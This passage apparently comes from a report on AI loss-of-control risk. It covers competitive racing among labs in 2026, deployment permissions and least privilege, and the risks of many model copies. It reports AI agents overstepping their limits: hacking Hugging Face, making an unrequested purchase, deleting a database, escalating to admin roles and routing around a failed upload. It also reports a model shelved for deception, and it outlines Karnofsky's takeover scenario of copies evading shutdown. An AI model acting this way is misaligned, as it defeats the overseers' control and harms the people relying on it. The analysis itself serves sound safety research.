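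In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power and reportedly never delivered it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a pressure that most race models leave out. Many AI developers are startups that spend far more than they earn, so their managers may take fewer precautions to keep the company in business, whether or not they want to win the race.

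### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

Governments can also penalize a company for restricting how its AI is used. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), the government had previously used that label for companies it believed were collaborating with foreign adversaries. Hegseth declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic. The company called the move "retaliatory and punitive".

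The courts have not settled whether the Pentagon may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the September ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

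Anthropic went to court over the designation, so the dispute is better evidence of pressure to loosen safety limits than of limits being loosened. It shows how a limit can put a company at a commercial disadvantage, because any rival willing to accept the military's terms could take the business. But the pressure came from a customer with the power to punish, and rivalry between labs would not have produced it alone.

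### When OpenAI slowed down

The best evidence against the models' prediction is OpenAI's response after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Around the same time, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in OpenAI's own framework. On August 18 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards would guide its pace. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to Constantin, the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing power, a heavy burden for a company whose rivals were still training.

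The company demanded more of itself over the following months. On September 28 it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. The same day, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

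In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the measures in that statement include training models without an internet connection and using a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

This is more restraint than the simplest race models allow, but it is limited evidence. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. The company also tightened its rules after an accident. On September 29 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If that is right, the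 year fits a pattern in which precautions catch up only after something goes wrong. That pattern would offer limited protection against takeover, which is irreversible.

Competition can also spread precautions. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies had since added filters comparable to its own against help with biological weapons. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and its rivals may have had other reasons. But if developers copy one another's risk-taking, as the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment seemed to, they may also copy caution.

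### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Dean Ball, who signed it, wrote that most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace that would still be much faster than today's.

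Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collects Ball's comment and others from the debate that followed. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued that the leading companies know they are unprepared for a runaway acceleration but feel caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. He suggested an industry agreement, exempt from parts of competition law, to share safety practices, fund independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays.

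The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected the comparison. Irving thought the danger had become so great that a lab would be right to stop capabilities research even if no other lab did, and that its example would make stopping easier for the rest. Irving added that this depends on the level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh's second model gives a similar result when the hazard is high enough. Mowshowitz didn't think the danger was that great yet but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

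The letter is evidence that many people inside the companies doubt the companies could slow down on their own, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard has been dropped. Senator Bernie Sanders made a more direct charge in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He quoted past statements in which each company had said it would stop or pause under certain conditions, and argued that those conditions had arrived. OpenAI did lock down Astra when it invoked its critical threshold, but it showed no interest in an extended pause.

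### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

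1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

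The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord adds no regulatory requirements or penalties and does not limit the speed of development, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

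Audits could ease a race if they showed each developer what its rivals were doing, because in several of the models firms restrain themselves more easily when they can see others doing the same. But under this accord auditors report to each company's own board, so competitors would learn little about how careful a lab had been. A lab could also keep to all four layers and still train as fast as it liked.

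### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier labs to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and would let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a broadly similar position, supporting pacing through collective action by the labs together with government measures that change their incentives.

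Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own benefit, often by backing rules that large, established companies can afford and newcomers can't. The suspicion is reasonable, since inspectors and mandatory assessments cost a small developer proportionally more. But company leaders may also sincerely want such rules, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests, so the request alone doesn't establish their motive.

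The details of a law that a firm supports would be better evidence of its motives. A firm seeking protection from competition would want heavy fixed costs for all developers, while one worried about a race would want limits that restrict the leaders most, including itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days after a much stronger model looks more like the second kind of rule. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, though only in a footnote to a voluntary policy.

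### The argument from rivalry with China

Opponents of any slowdown often reply that China would not slow down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers, set out the assumptions behind this argument before criticising it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. If all this holds, a government that restrains its own developers risks defeat. Supporters of the argument add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would hold back their work.

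The view has official support in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's later AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" to win the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise its payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs, with the original number first and the revised one second.

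| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The philosophers lower the payoff when both race because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

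States can steal models from labs whose security is still far from the highest level, copy them through ordinary access, or sabotage the leader's data centres. A small lead may therefore not bring dominance, which reduces the benefit of racing alone.

With the revised numbers, racing gains nothing over restraint when the rival holds back, but it is still better when the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much less. Let q be the chance that the rival races if the country does, and p the chance that it races if the country holds back. Racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and holding back is worth 3(1 − p). Restraint is better when

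p < 2q/3.

If a rival would respond to racing by racing 90% of the time, restraint is the better choice only if it lowers the chance that the rival races to below 60%. The philosophers meant their numbers as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows that a slight influence over the rival isn't enough, unless cooperation brings extra benefits, as they believe it does, or a shared catastrophe is much worse than the table's numbers imply.

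They think the influence is substantial, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. In 2025 they also saw no real AGI race between states, citing modest government investment in frontier systems, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They call that case unrealistic, but readers who disagree will find their reply incomplete.

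Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) also count against it. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system strong enough to overpower a foreign military would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control. The race is worth winning only if a very sudden jump in capability would give one side a decisive lead, and such a jump would also make control hardest.

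On this account the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. The remedy is a way for each to verify that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour verification, but they expect that better algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advanced AI, which would leave inspectors with much less to look for.

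### Telling competition apart from changed beliefs

A company might weaken a safeguard because its rivals are close, or because it has come to think the danger is smaller or the safeguard less useful. Anthropic told Business Insider that its February rewrite reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In its own announcement, Anthropic put more weight on other problems. It said that its tests for dangerous biological knowledge could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either, that politicians had turned towards economic growth and competitiveness, and that no company could meet the strongest security standard alone.

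A company with no rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and the same security problem, but it could have waited until it solved them without the risk of falling behind a competitor. So even the technical reasons don't rule out competition as a cause.

Anthropic seems to have changed its view of how much good a company does by stopping alone, and that view depends directly on what the company's rivals do. A fall in perceived danger explains the rewrite poorly, because on February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) noted that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

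OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after the hacking gave it new evidence of danger, even though it still had rivals. This suggests that beliefs about risk can outweigh competition, at least after a shock. Competition may still have had an effect, because without rivals the company might have acted on the earlier warnings or stopped for longer.

Researchers could distinguish the effects of competition from those of changed beliefs about risk by looking at which precautions a company relaxes. If its beliefs had changed, it should relax precautions whether or not they slow it down, whereas competition should mainly affect the ones that do. Timing would also help, since a change soon after a rival's release is more likely to be due to competition than one soon after a new test result. Published policies alone can't settle the question, because they don't show how carefully a company applies them.

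Incident counts might be better evidence of practice. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on a proposal by Tommy Shaffer Shane and Jess Whittlestone to monitor loss of control from public information, without the developers' cooperation. In an early effort, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour in chatbot conversations that users had shared between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising almost fivefold. But wider use and more capable models could produce such a rise even if every company had become more careful.

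Anthropic's appendix allows a cleaner test of competition's effect because it makes the company's duty to delay depend on its competitors' position. If the company waited while it had a clear lead, then resumed once a rival caught up, with no new evidence about the danger in between, competition would be the most likely reason for the change.

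## What deployed systems are given access to

The harm a model can do depends partly on where people use it. A made-up figure in a school newsletter causes some embarrassment, but if the same model makes up a figure while balancing supply and demand on a power grid, a city may lose electricity.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "deployment environment" for a system's use case together with the technical and institutional setting around it. They name three features that affect the risk of losing control:

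- Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI interacts with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud-computing platforms all rank high.
- Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection, computing power, personal conversations with users and links to other software.
- Permissions are authorisations for specific actions, such as running code, moving money or opening accounts online.

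Criticality mainly affects how bad a failure would be, while access and permissions also affect whether a failure can grow. A system that can open accounts and pay for computing power could use those resources to get more accounts and computing power. Criticality and access also vary separately. A model that summarises a reactor's temperature readings for an engineer works in a very critical setting with almost no access. An agent that shops and answers email for one household has wide access, but its mistakes affect few people.

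### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues use almost the same three headings in their November 2025 playbook. Their "deployment context" combines the environment, such as an intelligence agency, with the intended use, such as sorting incoming information. "Affordances" corresponds to "access" in the list above, and "permissions" means the same in both frameworks. Stix also belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the agreement isn't independent support.

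Withholding access from a system is safer than withholding permission. A system without access to a social media site can't post there even if it has permission, but one with access and no permission to post is limited to reading only if something enforces that limit. Stix and colleagues mention two cases where agents had the access they needed to act, and training or instructions failed to restrain them. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Another AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to change the code.

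Stix and colleagues accept that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they set both aside because researchers disagree about what to measure. Researchers have not settled which capabilities loss of control would require, such as whether an AI system would have to be able to copy itself, or which skills make up each capability. Companies also set different thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a model that had already sped up AI progress substantially. Several capabilities that each fall below a threshold might also be dangerous together, and researchers have not agreed on how to account for that.

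A deployer can avoid many of these disputes by looking at what it has connected a system to. It can't avoid them all, since the playbook's own checklist includes considering what a permission would let a system with these particular capabilities do. Permission to run code on a server is much riskier for a model that can find unknown security flaws than for one that can barely write a working script.

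### What makes a setting high-stakes

Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes if people can reasonably expect a malfunction there to do severe damage, and if the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure is likely to set off others before anyone can stop them. Malfunctions have worse consequences in such a setting, though they aren't necessarily more likely.

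Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes settings. The first two recur in their review of published scenarios, 12 of which they found concrete enough to estimate the cost. In one, AI systems running power grids impose increasingly long blackouts, take over power plants and shut out human operators, although they are only trying to optimise the energy supply. The estimated cost is about $2.3 trillion, assuming that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months. In another, a military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals, and both sides escalate. They include AI research because companies have strong incentives to automate it and because systems that improve their successors could speed up progress dangerously.

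The scenarios are weak evidence for this list. Two concrete scenarios involve infrastructure and two involve the military, and three of those four come from one 2025 article by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Published scenarios also show what writers have imagined, which may differ from what is likely. Better evidence comes from outside AI. US law defines critical infrastructure by the debilitating effect of losing it, and the US Army describes its own operations as inherently dangerous.

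A severe malfunction also falls far short of a takeover. A blackout or a mistaken air strike could kill many people and still leave humans in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. The three settings matter for takeover because each would help a misaligned system gain or keep control. Weapons provide force, infrastructure provides leverage over everyone who needs power and water, and a system that helps to train its successors could influence their goals.

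### The same model in an archive and in a targeting system

Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transcribes archived military documents with one in a military targeting system. Both operate in a military environment, but only the targeting system's context is high-stakes. This would be true even if the military used the same model for both jobs.

| | Archive | Targeting system |
|---|---|---|
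| Deployment context | Transcribing old documents, with years to correct a mistake | Helping officers decide what to strike, with minutes to correct a mistake |
| Affordances | Scanned pages and a folder for transcripts | Live sensor data, maps, a list of available weapons and a link to military units |
| Permissions | Read the scans and save transcripts | Read the data and suggest targets |
| Result of misreading one number | A wrong date in a catalogue | A strike on the wrong building |

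In this example, the targeting job and its affordances stay the same, and only what the model may do without asking changes. Suppose the model picks 1,000 targets a day and gets 10 of them wrong. The last column shows how many of those mistakes might get past the officers, again with invented numbers.

| The model's permission | What officers do | Mistaken strikes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest targets | Check each target against other sources and write the order | 1 |
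| Prepare orders | Read a finished order and confirm it | 4 |
| Send orders unless someone objects within a minute | Cancel the mistakes they notice in time | 8 |
| Send orders without asking | Read a log afterwards | 10 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. For honest mistakes, the final step makes only a modest difference, from 8 to 10, but it would matter far more if the model were misaligned. With any of the first three permissions, the model would have to get each harmful order past an officer, but with the last it could send a series of them before anyone read the log.

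The archive job could also become dangerous if the model were able to edit the database of schools and hospitals that targeting staff must avoid, because a wrong address in a transcript might then lead to deaths. Stix and colleagues therefore want deployers to check whether a permission would make a context high-stakes, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

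### High-stakes uses in 2026

Both military jobs have real counterparts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has offered staff a tool called GAMECHANGER for finding and understanding defence documents. It also supports the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help commanders make decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, ten times as many as was possible before. Every US combatant command was already using the system by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield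 Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

The Pentagon is also building Agent Network, a system of connected AI agents meant to give commanders better information faster. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said that it keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That description would fit an officer who investigates each target, but it would also fit one who only confirms finished orders and is far less likely to catch a mistake.

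Official evidence on critical infrastructure is less specific. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes AI agents as increasingly operating across critical infrastructure and defence, which could mean anything from drafting maintenance reports to opening valves. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. But they also write that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities", which suggests that some organisations already go beyond this advice.

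AI companies give their systems extensive access to internal research. At Anthropic, Claude works on the machines that train new models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes some actions there that an automated check stopped. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight to improve test scores, and people review the finished code in the morning.

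Claude's two actions can be explained without a hidden goal, and the check caught both. But they show how close an ordinary research assistant can be to the equipment a company's next models depend on.

### Why permissions widen

Approving an AI system's actions takes time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before every command and file change, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained. Users approved 97% of the requests, and many found ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking, a share that Anthropic found was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

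Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. Only 5% of users had allowed every command outright, but another 43% had allowed anything that ran through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything else on the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a file called setup.py authorises whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports about agents and users' files that the paper draws on, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

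People also have little reason to revoke permissions, because unused ones cause no visible trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who breaks into one minor tool the agent uses then gets all of the agent's access and can change contracts and approve payments.

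Competition discourages companies from restricting their AI systems. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that replaced approval prompts with automatic checks submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt the checks. A company that requires approval for every step gives up whatever part of that gain the checks caused. Stix and colleagues expect such incentives to weaken even careful limits over time.

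Agents can ask for approval less often without being under less control. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In Anthropic's own tests, the automatic check, which the company made the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. It also suspends standing rules that would let the agent run any code. Someone who used to approve every action is therefore probably safer with the check, even though the agent now works alone for longer.

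### Least privilege and its costs

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its job requires. Stix and colleagues demonstrate it with an agent that manages a user's email. The agent doesn't need the internet, because the user can supply the information for replies. It doesn't need to delete messages, because archiving them also clears the inbox and lets the user recover them. It can see when the user is busy but not the details of appointments, and it can attach files from a single folder that only the user can fill.

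Each limit on an agent's access removes a risk but also makes the agent less useful. An email agent without internet access can't check a train timetable before it agrees to a meeting. Stix and colleagues also suggest showing the agent only the current email thread so that it can't leak the rest of the inbox, but then it can't remind the user of a promise made in an older thread.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, which is that programs and users should have only the access their work requires. Organisations have mostly failed to follow it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed, so the problem is not specific to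 AI agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the impracticality of reissuing an employee's access for every task, which led companies to assign access by role. Because an agent's task arrives as text, software can work out what access the task needs and grant only that.

The same paper argues that this protection should hold however capable agents become, because no agent can misuse a credential that isn't there. But a capable agent might steal another credential or find a security flaw that makes the missing one unnecessary. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in the summer of 2026 by a route nobody had meant to give them. The software that assigns access can also make mistakes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the boundaries of a task may be ambiguous and that a manipulated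 request could obtain more access than anyone intended.

Agents also tend to use more power than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training them to tolerate temporary failures and use more powerful tools only as a last resort. This could help in cases like Claude's choice of an administrator role, but Operator's purchase showed that training alone is a weak guarantee.

If an agent's limits are so tight that it keeps stopping, users may widen its access until it no longer does, and end up with less protection than looser limits would have given them. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends counting wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Isolating an agent from the rest of a computer also creates extra work, because someone has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto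 mode*.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read freely and change files within the user's project, but they have to ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers restricted writing outside the project because the files there include the agent's own settings, and an agent that could edit those without asking could change its own permissions.

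Least privilege also depends on someone being able to foresee what a set of permissions allows. This gets harder as tools are added, since 5 tools form 10 pairs, while 20 tools form 190 pairs and 8,000 possible three-step sequences. Two agents can also be harmless separately but risky together, for example if one can read confidential files and pass notes to another that can send email. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing such combinations across an organisation's agents at the design stage, to find the ones that need extra approval or a redesign.

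That kind of analysis is less likely to catch routes that a system improvises. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic check stopped it. Developers partly intend such workarounds, because they design agents to look for another way after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

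Sometimes the access an AI system needs for its task is enough to let it cause harm. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it couldn't undo. Denying the assistant access to the booking system would have prevented this, but then it couldn't have booked classes. The problem is more serious in high-stakes settings such as running a power grid. An agent with that job has to be able to switch off parts of the grid, and this remains dangerous even if all its unnecessary permissions are removed. The deployer then has to decide whether to use the agent for that job at all.

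## How the number of copies and their shared design affect the risk

Deployers usually run more than one copy of a model. Once a developer has trained the model, running another copy takes only more computing power, and every copy has the same flaws because it has the same training. This can raise the risk of takeover in three ways. A rare failure has more chances to occur, the copies together can do far more than one system could, and a shared flaw can make many of them fail at the same time.

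### More chances for a rare failure

Suppose that each task carries a small probability p of a serious failure, and that tasks fail independently of one another. The chance that N tasks all go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a hypothetical failure rate of one task in a million, a million tasks have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The chance is under 10% for 100,000 tasks, and a failure is almost certain for ten million. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users gave it one task a week, this rate would produce about 1,200 failures every week.

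A single failure is still far from a takeover. In the sequence Sienicki and Sienicki set out, it would also have to do serious damage, spread widely, withstand attempts to stop it and leave no way to recover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one failure in a thousand spreads beyond the system where it began, and that people fail to contain one in a thousand of those. Then one task in a trillion leads to an uncontained failure. Over a million tasks, the chance of an uncontained failure is about one in a million, compared with 63% for a failure of any kind.

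A trillion tasks, only about 830 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, would bring the risk back up to 63%. But the formula assumes that p never changes, while developers fix faults and deployers add safeguards after something goes wrong. It therefore estimates the risk fairly well over a week of use but poorly over a decade. Even an uncontained failure would not necessarily be a takeover.

### A population of copies

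In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers, even if none of them was much more capable than a person. The argument, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives

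10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. The copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1. They could also earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

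The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky took them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need, choosing values that fit its arrival around 2036. If running a copy took ten times as much computation, which was the report's central estimate, the same training run would support only about 30 million copies. But the report's central estimates also assume that training would take more computation, and Karnofsky notes that using them throughout would give an even larger population.

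The number of copies matters only if they act together against people. Karnofsky assumes that they do and leaves the reasons to other posts. He says little about how they would coordinate, except to suggest that they could email one another. The argument therefore shows what AI systems might be able to do if they united, but gives no reason to expect that they would.

People could respond by switching off the servers, but Karnofsky expects that the copies would first secure computers that were hard to shut down. They might recruit human allies to rent servers under the allies' own names, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. Running only a few copies might not reduce the risk much, because the unused computing power would still exist, and a single system that broke into enough servers could use it to make more copies.

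Recent estimates suggest that the hardware for such a population may exist well before 2036. Li and Bye (2026) made one of these estimates in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in computing. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many AI chips manufacturers could make, because this memory limits chip production. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once.

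| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time workers with the same weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Today's most capable models | Tens to hundreds of millions | 140 million to 700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model | About 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The last column is larger because agents can work nights and weekends. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

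These agents differ from Karnofsky's copies in ways that matter for takeover. Each agent in this estimate is one continuously running session of a model. The estimate compares only hours, so it doesn't show that an agent could do a worker's job. Karnofsky's copies also all run one developer's model, whereas the world's chips belong to many companies that run many models. Delays in building data centres could postpone the use of some of these chips.

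The capacity to run agents is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a given model was growing 3.4-fold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power and could produce about 500 million tokens a second on the long tasks typical of agents. That would be enough to run about 14 million agents at 35 tokens a second each, the minimum speed in that analysis.

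A shortage of computing power might make a hidden population of copies easier to notice, because the copies would take capacity from paying customers. Li and Bye also consider the opposite possibility, that companies build more capacity than anyone wants to use. That would be closer to the situation Karnofsky worries about, in which one escaped system has plenty of idle hardware to copy itself onto.

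### Failures that happen together

Suppose a deployer relies on three safeguards, each of which fails one time in a thousand. (The numbers here are illustrative.) If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a blind spot in a model that they all use. This shared cause occurs one time in 10,000, and the chance that all three fail becomes

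0.0001 + 0.0009³ ≈ 0.0001.

That is about 100,000 times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot or making the unshared failures rarer would hardly change the result.

Shared flaws can make rare failures happen all at once. If a million copies each do one task with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy fails. If all the copies fail on exactly the same occasions, the chance of any failure drops to one in a million, but every copy then fails at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but the difference matters a lot for takeover risk because people can deal with one rogue agent far more easily than with a million.

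Systems sold under different brands can still share a design. Choi and colleagues note that developers have built most modern language systems by adapting a small number of underlying models, so nearly all of them may inherit the same biases. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms that followed similar rules suddenly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The losses didn't last, and a takeover would also require something to prevent recovery.

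### How similar different models' errors are

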